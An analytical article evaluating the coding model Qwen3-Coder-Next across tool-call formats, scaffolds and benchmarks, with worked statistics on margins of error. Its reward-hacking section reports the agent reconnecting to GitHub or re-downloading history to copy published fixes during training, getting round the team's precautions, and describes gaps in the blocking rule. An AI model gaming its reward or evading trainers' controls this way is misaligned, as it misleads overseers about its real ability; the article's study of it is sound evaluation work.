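In a discussion on Qwen's Hugging Face page, a user of the scaffold OpenCode reported that Qwen3-Coder-Next often left out a colon and a quotation mark in its JSON. This happened with three compressed versions and two programs, so the user suspected the model. Another user replied that the model doesn't write JSON at all with its standard template, which makes the parser the more likely cause. In another thread there, a user got endless exclamation marks on long inputs with the parser that the model card recommends. Switching parsers solved the problem, but someone else found that the second parser returned calls without arguments. These are individual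 reports, but they are a good reason to try another parser before blaming the model.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues traced a similar fault in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (2026). OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 42% on SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold, although OpenAI reports 62%. The model sometimes produced a formatting marker in the wrong place, and the server software then made it part of the tool's name. In one run, the model tried to read a file, but the scaffold rejected the call because no tool had the altered name. The model couldn't see the stray marker, so it responded as if it had made a mistake, failed again and stopped trying to read the file. After the team changed the software to discard such responses and request new ones, the same model scored 64.6%.

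### What carries over from one scaffold to another

The Qwen3-Coder-480B runs used for mid-training came from six scaffolds, including SWE-agent, OpenHands and Qwen Code. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, more training on runs from one scaffold steadily improved results in that scaffold but helped much less in others.

Transfer was also uneven. Models trained on OpenHands runs did poorly in SWE-agent, while models trained on SWE-agent runs did moderately well in OpenHands. The Qwen team attributes this to OpenHands being highly specialized for software engineering, so a model may learn habits that work only with OpenHands' tools. This is plausible, but the two scaffolds differ in their tools, instructions and call formats. Running one scaffold with two formats would show how much of the loss comes from the format alone.

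Models from other companies may have the same problem. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique` to edit calls in a scaffold called Pi. The edits in the calls he inspected were correct, but Pi rejected them because of the extra fields. In one user's session, this happened in about 20% of Opus 4.8's attempts. Older Claude models didn't make this mistake.

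Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something close to it. Claude Code silently drops unknown fields and accepts several names for the same field. If the training scaffold did this too, a malformed call could still lead to a solved task and a full reward, so training wouldn't discourage such calls. He can't see Anthropic's training, so this remains a hypothesis. The errors disappeared in his tests when he turned on strict mode, which presumably prevents the model from producing any field that the tool doesn't allow.

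### Training on 21 formats

To address this, the Qwen team trained the model on 21 templates, each a set of rules for describing tools, calling them and returning their results. The templates came from scaffolds such as Cline and from other open-weight models, including DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and gpt-oss. They describe tools in JSON, XML, plain text or TypeScript. The format of the calls also varies, and in a few templates they look like lines of Python.

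The team tested this by varying the number of templates in training while keeping the amount of data and the other settings the same. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose as the number of templates increased, even though each template had fewer examples.

The team concludes that variety helps a model handle new formats, but the experiment supports this only indirectly. SWE-bench Verified measures fixed bugs, and the improvement could partly come from adding a template similar to the one used in the test. A more direct experiment would leave one format out of training and test the model on it.

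### A penalty for the malformed call

The second remedy was to penalize malformed tool calls during the software engineering specialist's reinforcement learning. The main reward covers the whole run, so without the penalty, training on a run that recovered from a malformed call and fixed the bug would also make the malformed call more likely.

The team therefore checked the format of every call with fixed rules and penalized only the tokens of invalid ones. In simplified form, the training signal for token t is

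Aₜ = A − λbₜ

where A is the score of the whole run compared with other attempts at the same task, bₜ is 1 inside a malformed call and 0 elsewhere, and λ is the size of the penalty. The team hasn't published its exact formula. Suppose a successful run has an A of 1.6 and λ is 2. The signal is then −0.4 for the malformed call and 1.6 for the rest of the run, so training discourages the error without discouraging the repair.

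This is the opposite of the forgiving training that Ronacher suspects Claude received. The team reports that removing malformed calls from the example runs also improved results in code editors and command-line tools, partly because the agent wasted fewer turns on retries.

### The in-house format test

The team measured the result with a test built from the instructions and call formats of five scaffolds. Each question checks whether the model can follow the instructions and write a call in exactly the required format. The table gives the scores for some of the ten models.

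| Model | Lowest of five scaffolds | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.0 | 98.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 100.0 | 85.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 84.0 | 49.3 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next is close to the top and has no very weak result. For some other models, the averages hide large differences between scaffolds. GLM-4.7 scored at least 64 in four scaffolds and 0 in the fifth, which looks more like it broke one rule every time than like a general weakness.

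The team published neither the questions nor the names of the scaffolds, so nobody else can repeat the test or find out whether its formats were among the 21 used in training. According to the technical report, the team also used in-house benchmarks to help choose its training data. If this test was one of them, Qwen3-Coder-Next had an advantage over the other models. The test is still reasonable evidence that the model can switch between several formats, and DeepSeek-V3.2's slightly higher score suggests that the questions don't simply favor Qwen's own conventions. The test is much weaker evidence that the model will handle a format its developers have never seen.

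GPT-5.2's low score doesn't mean it is a poor coding agent. It scored 79.3% on SWE-bench Verified when Gupta and colleagues ran it in a scaffold with a patch tool designed for GPT models. They also adapted tools for other models. Grok 4.20, for instance, did better with separate tools for reading and editing than with one tool for both.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0 in four setups

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a public check on the claim of robustness. It has 89 tasks for an agent at a command line, such as training a text classifier or getting the video game Doom to run on a different type of processor. The Qwen team ran the benchmark in Claude Code, Alibaba's Qwen Code, and two versions of Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. One version uses XML-style calls and the other uses JSON.

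| Model | Terminus 2, XML | Terminus 2, JSON | Claude Code | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 34.2% | 36.2% | 30.9% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7% | 51.7% | 41.6% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 51.7% |

The two Terminus columns come close to the missing experiment, which would test one scaffold with two formats. Switching from XML to JSON changed Qwen3-Coder-Next's score by only 2 points, compared with 7.8 for GLM-4.7 and 10.6 for Kimi-K2.5. This supports the claim that the model can handle different formats.

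Changing the whole scaffold made a larger difference. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 10.4 points lower in Qwen Code than in Terminus 2 with JSON, a loss of more than a quarter of its best score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about the same share, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about a tenth. The Qwen team calls its model's performance across these setups "consistent", which describes the results across formats better than those across scaffolds. The model scored lowest in Qwen Code, Alibaba's own scaffold, even though its training data included runs from it. Both Claude models also did worst there, so Qwen Code itself is probably part of the cause.

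Chance could account for some of these differences, since the benchmark has so few tasks. Gupta and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder-Next five times on each task in their own scaffold and measured a score of 38.9%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. If the Qwen team's scores are about as uncertain, the 2-point difference between formats could be noise, but the 10.4-point difference between scaffolds probably isn't. Gupta and colleagues had also removed the benchmark's memory and time limits, which typically raises scores by 5 to 10 points. With the time limit in place, a slow server or download leaves the agent less time for the task.

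### A valid call can still be wrong

Writing a valid call and choosing a useful one are separate skills. The agent's first edit in the web-shop example, which always added one page, would have passed any format check. The two skills are only loosely related across models. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 8.3 points in the format test, but scored 39.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 using Terminus 2 with JSON, 12.4 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5.

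The effect of format errors depends on how the scaffold handles them. Suppose 92.7% of an agent's calls are valid and a task takes 100 valid calls. If the scaffold returns a clear error after each malformed call and lets the model try again, the agent needs about 8 extra calls. If one malformed call ended the run, only about 1 run in 2,000 would get through all 100. Most scaffolds allow retries, so a few malformed calls mainly make the run slower and use more tokens.

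## Reward hacking during training and leaked answers in tests

The software engineering specialist earned its main reward when its changes to a project passed the task's tests. Many of its tasks came from public projects whose programmers had already fixed the bug, and late in reinforcement learning it learned to pass the tests by fetching their fix online instead of working out its own. The Qwen team blocked this during training, but a similar shortcut is still available in the public version of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that outsiders have used to evaluate the finished model.

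### Reward hacking, leakage and contamination

Reward hacking means earning the training reward without doing the intended task, and it can happen without a leaked answer. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) describe a crash that occurred when a program called PHP's `range` function with a number and an empty list. A crude patch can stop the crash by raising an error for inputs of mixed types. This patch passes the crash test and PHP's older tests, but it breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP deliberately allows. If those tests alone decided the reward, the crude patch would earn as much as a proper one.

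Leakage means the answer is somewhere in the environment where the agent works. In the web-shop example, the project folder might still contain a later version in which `page_count` already rounds up. Contamination means the answer was in the training data, so the model may reproduce `ceil(products / 10)` from memory.

A model can find a benchmark's answers in the task folder or remember them from its training data. Cleaning the folder prevents only the first, and keeping the benchmark out of the training data prevents only the second. Answers left in the folder lead to reward hacking when this happens during training and the reward makes the agent more likely to use them.

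### How the agent got around the first precautions

Most software projects record their history with a program called Git, and each recorded change is called a commit. A task's environment should contain the project as it was just before the fix. But it may also contain later commits, including the fix itself, depending on how the builders copied the project.

Developers already knew about this leak, and the Qwen team took the usual precautions of removing the links to each project's online copy, along with the branches and tags, which are labels that can lead to later commits. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, new forms of reward hacking then appeared in the later stages of reinforcement learning, when the agent restored the connection to GitHub or downloaded the project's history again. The team writes that the agent learned this by itself as it became more capable,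 and that the team knows of no earlier report of such behaviour.

The arithmetic of the reward helps explain how a rare trick can spread. Suppose the team scored attempts as in its earlier MegaFlow setup, where the signal A compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. If 1 of 16 attempts succeeds with a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the successful attempt has

A = (1 − 1/16) / √(1/16 × 15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9

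If 12 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an A of only about 0.6. Training therefore reinforces fetching the fix most strongly on hard tasks, where attempts that don't fetch it nearly always fail.

Runs like these can also harm models trained later. Le and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models on runs that passed a benchmark, so every false pass becomes an example to imitate.

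### A rule that blocks some network calls

The team responded by blocking any tool call that contains both a link to a code repository and a keyword for network access. The software also tells the agent that the action is prohibited. This message is probably useful, because an agent that saw only a failed connection might treat it as a technical fault and spend many turns trying to fix it.

Such a rule may stop an agent from installing a legitimate component directly from its repository, and it can miss a route that doesn't mention the repository. Le and colleagues watched agents with web search look up a bug report's number and retrieve the published fix word for word.

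Cutting the network connection would close all of these routes. The Qwen team considered this unreasonable because agents need the network to set up environments, read documentation and install packages. This is a fair concern, since an agent that can't install a required library may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill. But the team's own tasks came as ready-to-run images with the main libraries already installed, and Zheng and colleagues managed to run their tests with every connection blocked except the one to the model. A compromise would be to allow connections only to a store of packages from before the date of the fix, though this would take more work to maintain than a text rule.

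### Were the hacks "effectively eliminated"?

With the rule in place, the specialist's score on SWE-bench Verified rose during training, and its average run grew from about 50 turns to 130. The Qwen team interprets the longer runs as a sign of a new ability to work through long tasks. The longer runs are also weak evidence that the agent had stopped copying, since downloading a finished fix should take only a few turns. However, the team gives no average for training without the rule, and some of the extra turns could have gone into blocked calls or searches for another way to get the answer.

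The main evidence is the team's manual inspection of the runs, which it says confirms that the hacks were "effectively eliminated". The team doesn't say how many runs it read, how it chose them or what it counted as a hack.

The number of runs checked determines how common undetected hacks could still be. If a fraction p of all runs contain a hack, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n. After 100 clean runs, up to 3% of all runs could still contain a hack, or about 30 per training step in the earlier setup with 1,024 attempts per step. After 1,000 clean runs, the limit would be about 3 per step. Both limits assume that the readers recognized every hack, which is harder for an unfamiliar trick than for the ones that prompted the rule.

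So the claim is plausible for the known routes to GitHub, which the rule targets, but less convincing for reward hacking in general. A network rule can't detect a patch that passes a weak verifier without fixing the bug. The team could have strengthened its case by testing the trained specialist with and without network access. Similar scores would have suggested that outside answers contributed little.

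The rule is also part of the training software, so the downloadable model doesn't include it. Training with the rule may have weakened the model's habit of fetching fixes, but a user who gives Qwen3-Coder-Next open network access has no such block unless the scaffold provides one.

### Later history in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which generally require larger changes than SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its ready-made containers open each project at the right starting point, but many still hold later commits. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) measured how much these later commits affect scores.

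They made cleaned copies of the containers with the same files and earlier history, but without the later commits. Internet access was off in both versions, so an agent could find a leaked fix only inside the container. In another experiment with the public containers, they told the agent to read each file's history before editing it and to search the whole project history for the names mentioned in the task. The table shows the results for four Qwen models, with margins of error of about 1.6 points.

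| Model | Cleaned containers | Public containers, usual instructions | Public containers, told to inspect history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 43.39% | 57.75% | 64.51% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.68% | 51.40% | 66.81% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47.68% | 47.44% | 55.51% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 45.22% | 46.70% | 48.91% |

Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 21.12 points higher when instructed to inspect the history than it did in the cleaned containers. Gupta and colleagues highlight this figure, but leaked answers may not account for all of it. The instruction might also help a little by leading the agent to useful older commits, which are fair to read. Their paper lists only one score for the cleaned containers, apparently with the usual instructions. Running the cleaned containers with the same instruction would separate the two effects.

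Gupta and colleagues' main results give Qwen3-Coder-Next a score of 57.75%. According to the appendices, this score comes from the public containers with the usual instructions, which tell the agent to explore the project, reproduce the error, edit the code and check the result, but don't mention the project's history. The model therefore gained 14.36 points over the cleaned containers without being prompted to look at the history. The introduction puts the inflation at "up to 6.9%", which matches the largest gap among 13 proprietary models, that of Claude Opus 4.6. The gap for Qwen3-Coder-Next is more than twice as large.

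They also estimate that leaked fixes account for 18.11 of the 57.75 points, or nearly a third of the tasks the model solved. The score fell by less than that after cleaning, perhaps because the model could solve some of these tasks without the leak.

The leak changes how the models rank. Qwen3-Coder-Next comes first among the four Qwen models in the public containers with the usual instructions, but last in the cleaned ones. It scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 in the public containers (57.75% against 57.45%), but 7 points lower in the cleaned ones. Other models hardly used the leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored half a point higher after the cleaning, a difference that could be due to chance.

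It isn't clear why Qwen3-Coder-Next used the history so much more than the other Qwen models did. It may have learned the behavior during reinforcement learning, or during mid-training from the older Qwen3-Coder-480B's runs. Reading old commits may have started as a legitimate way to understand bugs. Testing checkpoints from before and after each training stage in both sets of containers would show when the behavior appeared.

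For most proprietary models, Gupta and colleagues measured exposure more directly, by counting solved tasks in which the agent had opened the commit that contained the fix. This happened in 5.33% of all tasks for GPT-5.4 and 4.67% for Claude Opus 4.6. The count is a lower limit because it leaves out cases where the agent found the same change in a neighbouring commit or learned the location of the bug from a commit's description. But opening the fix doesn't prove the agent needed it, and GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3.32 points in the cleaned containers.

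SWE-bench Multilingual has the same problem as SWE-Bench Pro. Zheng and colleagues found later commits in some of its environments and removed them before testing.

### Where the published 44.3% comes from

Gupta and colleagues compare their score of 57.75% with a published score of 44.3% and mark it as exceeded. In the cleaned containers, the model scored 43.39%, slightly below the published score.

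The 44.3% isn't in the results tables of the February technical report, which give 42.7% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 38.7% with the smaller mini-SWE-agent. Alibaba Cloud's announcement shows its SWE-Bench Pro results only as charts. SoftwareSeni's comparison of coding models also gives 44.3%, alongside scores for two competitors that look older. The team therefore probably published the number in the launch charts or the first version of the technical report and later replaced it.

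| Model | Scores listed by SoftwareSeni | Technical report, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.3% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 46.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 40.6% | 45.1% |

The Qwen model's score changed little, but it went from leading both competitors by more than 3 points to trailing them by more than 2. The technical report doesn't explain the revision. Citing the 44.3% next to the other models' older scores gives too favourable a picture of Qwen3-Coder-Next.

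For its own tests, the Qwen team removed the links, branches and tags from the projects for every model. It doesn't say whether the network rule was also active. Its score of 42.7% is close to the 43.39% that Gupta and colleagues measured offline in cleaned containers. The scaffolds differ, so the match could partly be luck, but it suggests that leaked fixes did little to raise the team's score. A score in the low forties is therefore the best estimate for this model on SWE-Bench Pro, and the 57.75% isn't a reliable measure of its skill at repairing code. Even the lower figure could include some contamination, because cleaning a container doesn't remove anything the model memorized in training.

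### When is reading the history cheating?

Programmers routinely look through a project's history. In the web-shop example, an old commit might show that someone replaced a correct formula with `products // 10` to make the code simpler, which would help explain the bug and suggest a fix. Gupta and colleagues classify the agents' actions using a scheme that puts looking at history in the same category as listing a project's files. An agent that looks at the history may just be trying to understand the project.

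A benchmark can reasonably use dates to decide what information an agent may see. A programmer who received the bug report could have read every earlier commit but none of the later ones. The cleaned containers follow this principle, so an agent can still search the earlier history but can't find the fix. This makes the score fair without anyone having to guess the agent's intent.

Whether the agent cheated is a separate question that depends more on the rules it was given. In the AWS experiment with the added instruction, the agent did what it was told, so it didn't cheat, even though the resulting score is invalid. With the usual instructions, it searched material that the test's designers had left in the container by mistake. Its behavior in the Qwen team's training looks more like cheating, because it restored a connection that the team had deliberately removed. But the technical report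 doesn't say whether the agent's instructions prohibited this before the blocking rule existed, and the agent may have connected the project to GitHub as an ordinary setup step. The case for calling it cheating would be much stronger if the agent looked for another route after receiving the message about a prohibited action.

In everyday work, fetching an existing fix is often the right thing to do. If the web shop's bug were in a public library, the shop's owner would probably prefer the library's tested fix to a new one written by an agent. The owner would still want to know where the code came from, to check its licence and to avoid mistaking a copied fix for evidence that the agent can fix bugs in the shop's private code, which have no published fixes.

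## What a score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified shows

Alibaba reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next scores over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A team at AWS got about the same score using its own scaffold, so the measurement is credible. The score is less reliable for predicting how often the model will fix other bugs. Some of the benchmark's tests are faulty, its answers are public, and the model solved only 40.0% and 54.4% of two sets of newer tasks.

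### How one task works

Each task starts from a report of a bug that a project's programmers have already fixed. The agent gets the report and the project's code from just before the fix. It can read, run and edit the code, but it doesn't get the tests that will grade its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of grading tests. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set, called regression tests, pass both before and after the human fix and catch changes that break something else.

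In the web-shop example, the agent's first edit would pass the new test with 101 products but fail a regression test with 100. The task would count as failed, because the benchmark gives no partial credit.

One real task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its login function looked in the database even when nobody had entered a username. The programmers fixed this with two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. Many of the repairs are about this simple. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the whole patch in a single edit in 70% of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 77%.

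When the agent stops, the test software saves its changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. An agent can therefore fail if it renames a function and updates the project's tests to match, because the original tests still call the old name. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, tells agents not to modify the tests, according to its description of the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*.

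"Verified" means that people checked the tasks. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks, many with vague bug reports or unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and kept 500.

### Three scores and their margin of error

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives results for three scaffolds. The Qwen team ran the comparison models itself under the same conditions, which is fairer than copying scores from other companies' announcements.

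| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Qwen3-Coder-Next is last but one in the first column and second in the next. To tell whether such differences mean anything, one needs the sampling error. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

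1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

On 500 tasks, a score of 71% has a 95% margin of error of 4.0 percentage points. A single run with that score is therefore compatible with a true rate from 67% to 75% on tasks of this kind.

Two models attempt the same 500 tasks, so a hard task usually lowers both scores, and the margin of error for the difference between them depends on how often the models disagree. The margin would be 5.6 points if each model had attempted its own random set of 500 tasks. If the first model alone solves b tasks and the second alone solves c, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(b + c)/500, which is 3.0 points for 60 disagreements and 3.9 points for 100. The AWS results below imply that even two runs of Qwen3-Coder-Next disagree on nearly 60 tasks, so a lead of less than 3 points is probably noise. A lead of more than 6 points is probably real, and a lead between 3 and 6 points is uncertain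 without the results for each task.

Only Claude Opus 4.5 clearly leads Qwen3-Coder-Next, by 6.7 to 7.7 points in every scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 5.4 points ahead in SWE-agent and 2.7 behind in mini-SWE-agent. Each of the four other downloadable models is ahead of Qwen3-Coder-Next in one scaffold and behind it in any others where it has a score, with no gap larger than 4.2 points. The table has 17 comparisons with Qwen3-Coder-Next, enough that about one would look significant by chance even if all the models were equally good.

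The 0.7-point spread between Qwen3-Coder-Next's own three scores is also well within the noise. A single run on 500 tasks can only produce a multiple of 0.2%. All the comparison scores are multiples of 0.2%, but two of Qwen3-Coder-Next's scores, 71.1% and 71.3%, are not. These two are probably averages of two or more runs, which would make them slightly less noisy than the others.

### The re-test at AWS

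Gupta and colleagues ran the model five times on all 500 tasks in their own scaffold, with internet access off so that the agent couldn't fetch published fixes. They counted every failure against the model, including those caused by their own equipment. The model scored 72.44%, with a stated margin of 1.75 points, compared with Alibaba's published 71.3%.

This is good evidence that Alibaba's score doesn't depend on a specially tuned scaffold. However, leaked project history raised the same model's score on the public version of SWE-Bench Pro, and it might have done the same on SWE-bench Verified. The containers for SWE-bench Verified are supposed to hide project history from after the bug report, but Gupta and colleagues report a comparison with cleaned containers only for SWE-Bench Pro.

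The formula above gives their margin of 1.75 points when n = 2,500, the total number of attempts. This treats five attempts at one task like attempts at five different tasks. But if the model has failed four times to fix a bug in Django, it will probably fail the fifth time too, so the last attempt adds little information.

Another of their figures shows how much this matters. The model solved 78.20% of tasks in at least one of two attempts, a measure called pass@2. The average success of a single attempt is pass@1. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving task i. Two attempts both fail with a chance of (1 − pᵢ)², so pass@2 is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)². Subtracting pass@1, which is the average of pᵢ, gives

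average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 0.7820 − 0.7244 = 0.0576

This is the part of the variance that comes from luck within a task. (Doubling it gives the share of tasks on which two runs disagree, 11.5% or about 58 tasks.) The total variance of an attempt is 0.7244 × 0.2756 = 0.1996, so the remaining 0.1420, or 71%, comes from differences between tasks. For five runs on 500 new tasks of the same kind, the margin is then

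1.96 × √((0.1420 + 0.0576/5)/500) = 0.034

or 3.4 points, about twice the published figure. For five more runs on the same 500 tasks it would be only 0.9 points. The published margin is too wide for someone who wants to repeat the experiment and too narrow for someone who wants to know how the model will do on other bugs.

Running the model more often would barely narrow the margin of error for new tasks, which would still be 3.3 points after an unlimited number of runs. Using more tasks would narrow it. The 3.4-point margin is probably too small, because the calculation treats the 500 tasks as unrelated. They come from only 12 projects, and a model that knows Django well has an advantage on every Django task.

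### Faulty tests

In February 2026, three weeks after the release of Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It cited faulty tests and contamination.

OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

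The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that code could pass only by matching details of the human fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the bug report is a request for diagrams that show the types of variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human programmer wrote as part of the fix. That name does not appear in the report, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

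Another 18.8% had tests for things the task description didn't mention. One comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, where a programmer had fixed three problems with the same function in a single pull request. The task describes one of the problems but tests for all three, so agents often failed after fixing only the one described.

The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the unaudited tasks. Even 16.4% is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

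By themselves, faulty tests make a model look worse than it is. Gupta and colleagues' 72.44% corresponds to about 362 of the 500 tasks. If Qwen3-Coder-Next had solved none of the 82 faulty ones, it would have solved 362 of the other 418, or 87%. Its actual score on those 418 is presumably lower, because models solve some faulty tasks.

### Remembered answers

The other problem, contamination, makes models look better than they are. The bug reports and their fixes have been public on GitHub for years, and developers train models on code from GitHub.

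OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some fixes that would have been very hard to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the changed lines word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for a Django task, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

There are also signs that such knowledge raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new setting called `edit_only`, though this isn't clear from the bug report. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting of this name around version 4.1.

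Later scores suggest the same thing. Gupta and colleagues measured 96.60% for Claude Opus 5.0, or 483 tasks. Only 418 tasks remain without the 82 faulty ones, so Opus 5.0 must have solved at least 65 of the faulty tasks. Perhaps some of the faults were less serious than the engineers thought, or the model is good at guessing what a project's programmers would have done. It could also have remembered the published fixes, and the score alone can't show which explanation is right.

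Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 362 tasks, fewer than 418, so the same arithmetic doesn't show whether it memorized any solutions. OpenAI didn't test any Qwen model. Contamination is still plausible, because the training data includes code from GitHub up to September 2025. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team removed pull requests that overlap with its benchmarks. This helps, but a fix also remains in every later version of the project. Django's current source code, for example, contains the two lines that stop a login without a username. Unless the team also filtered the whole repositories in its training data, the model was probably trained on many of the corrected files.

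### What the benchmark is still good for

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and Vals AI, a company that tests language models, lists it as archived. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

Despite its flaws, SWE-bench Verified can still separate models that are far apart. In Gupta and colleagues' scaffold, the older Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B scored 51.36%, 21 points below Qwen3-Coder-Next, a gap that sampling error or a few dozen bad tasks would not easily explain. The benchmark is much less useful for ranking models within a few points of each other or comparing scores from different sources. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. When it upgraded its scaffold,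 environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly for the same models.

Qwen3-Coder-Next's score above 70% shows that it can usually fix a small, well-described bug in a well-known Python project. In early 2026, that score was close to those of the best downloadable models. The best models now score above 95%, so it is no longer outstanding.

### Fresh tasks on SWE-rebench

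One way to avoid contamination is to test a model on bugs that programmers fixed after its training data was collected. Badertdinov and colleagues designed their SWE-rebench pipeline partly to do this, since static benchmarks soon go out of date. Besides the training tasks described earlier, the project maintains a public leaderboard with new tasks from recent pull requests.

SWE-rebench runs every model itself, five times per task, with the same simple scaffold and instructions. Its January 2026 round had 48 tasks, according to AI-Radar, and Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 40.0% of them per attempt. It solved 64.6%, or 31 tasks, at least once in five attempts. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Tops SWE-rebench at Pass@5 With Only 3B Active Parameters* reports the 64.6% figure, but its headline is wrong because its table gives Claude Code 70.8%. The leaderboard's notes correctly rank the model in the top two overall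 and first among open models on this measure.

In the February round, SWE-rebench lists Qwen3-Coder-Next with 54.4% per attempt on 57 new tasks and 63.2%, or 36 tasks, in five attempts. The organizers had changed the rules in the meantime:

- They dropped a limit of 80 steps per run, leaving a context window of 128,000 tokens as the only limit on the model.
- They removed a worked example from the instructions, since current models no longer need one.
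- For some tasks, they added the names and descriptions of functions that the tests call. This deals with the fault in the pylint task, where the agent had no way of knowing the right name.

Removing the step limit probably helped this model a great deal, since it used about 154 turns per task in February. If its runs were similarly long in January, the limit must have cut many of them off. The scores fit this explanation. In January, an average attempt solved only 62% as many tasks as five attempts together (40.0 ÷ 64.6), compared with 86% in February. The January ratio would be low if the agent sometimes finished a task just within the limit and sometimes ran out of steps. GLM-5's ratio was already 84% in January and rose only to 89%.

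Long runs are expensive, however. The model used 8.1 million tokens per task, more than any other model on the leaderboard, although 98.5% of these were repeated text that the software had stored. SWE-rebench's organizers estimate the cost at $1.67 per task, compared with $1.12 for Claude Opus 4.6. Dividing by the success rates gives $3.07 and $1.72 per solved task. In January, the organizers charged the model's stored text at the full input price because many providers offered no discount for it. If they did the same in February, users who choose a provider with a discount, or run the model on a suitable machine of their own, would pay far less.

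The leaderboard also gives a standard error of 0.62 points for the February score, which measures only how much the five runs differed on the same 57 tasks. With so few tasks, the margin of error for new ones is about 11 to 13 points, depending on how the successes are spread. In January it was about 10 to 14. Chance differences in which tasks were selected could therefore explain the 14.4-point rise between the rounds. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a larger set of 110 tasks from March to May 2026, which would reduce the margin for a single run to about 9 points.

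### What five attempts reveal

Pass@5 is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of five attempts. For a single task with a success chance of p, it is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

Qwen3-Coder-Next left 17 of the 48 January tasks unsolved after five attempts at each. If its chance of solving each task had been the same 40%, all five attempts would have failed on only 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the tasks, or about 4, and pass@5 would have been 92%.

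The tasks must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty for this model. For instance, a 62% chance of success on each of 31 tasks and no chance on the other 17 would give a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@5 of 64%, very close to the actual results. The real distribution is surely less simple, but the model fixes some bugs nearly every time and others never, rather than having a two-in-five chance on every bug.

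A high pass@5 is useful only to someone who can recognize the successful attempt. The leaderboard uses hidden tests for this, but the owner of the web shop has only the shop's existing tests. Five patches might pass all of those while only one handles 101 products correctly. Pass@5 is therefore the highest success rate a user could get from five attempts, and with weak tests the gain over a single attempt may be close to nothing.

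The model's high rank on this measure in January also didn't last. Its pass@5 hardly changed in February, but most other models' scores rose, and 22 of the 34 entries on the leaderboard scored higher than it did. Some of the January result was probably luck, since there are only 48 tasks and each one changes pass@5 by 2 points.

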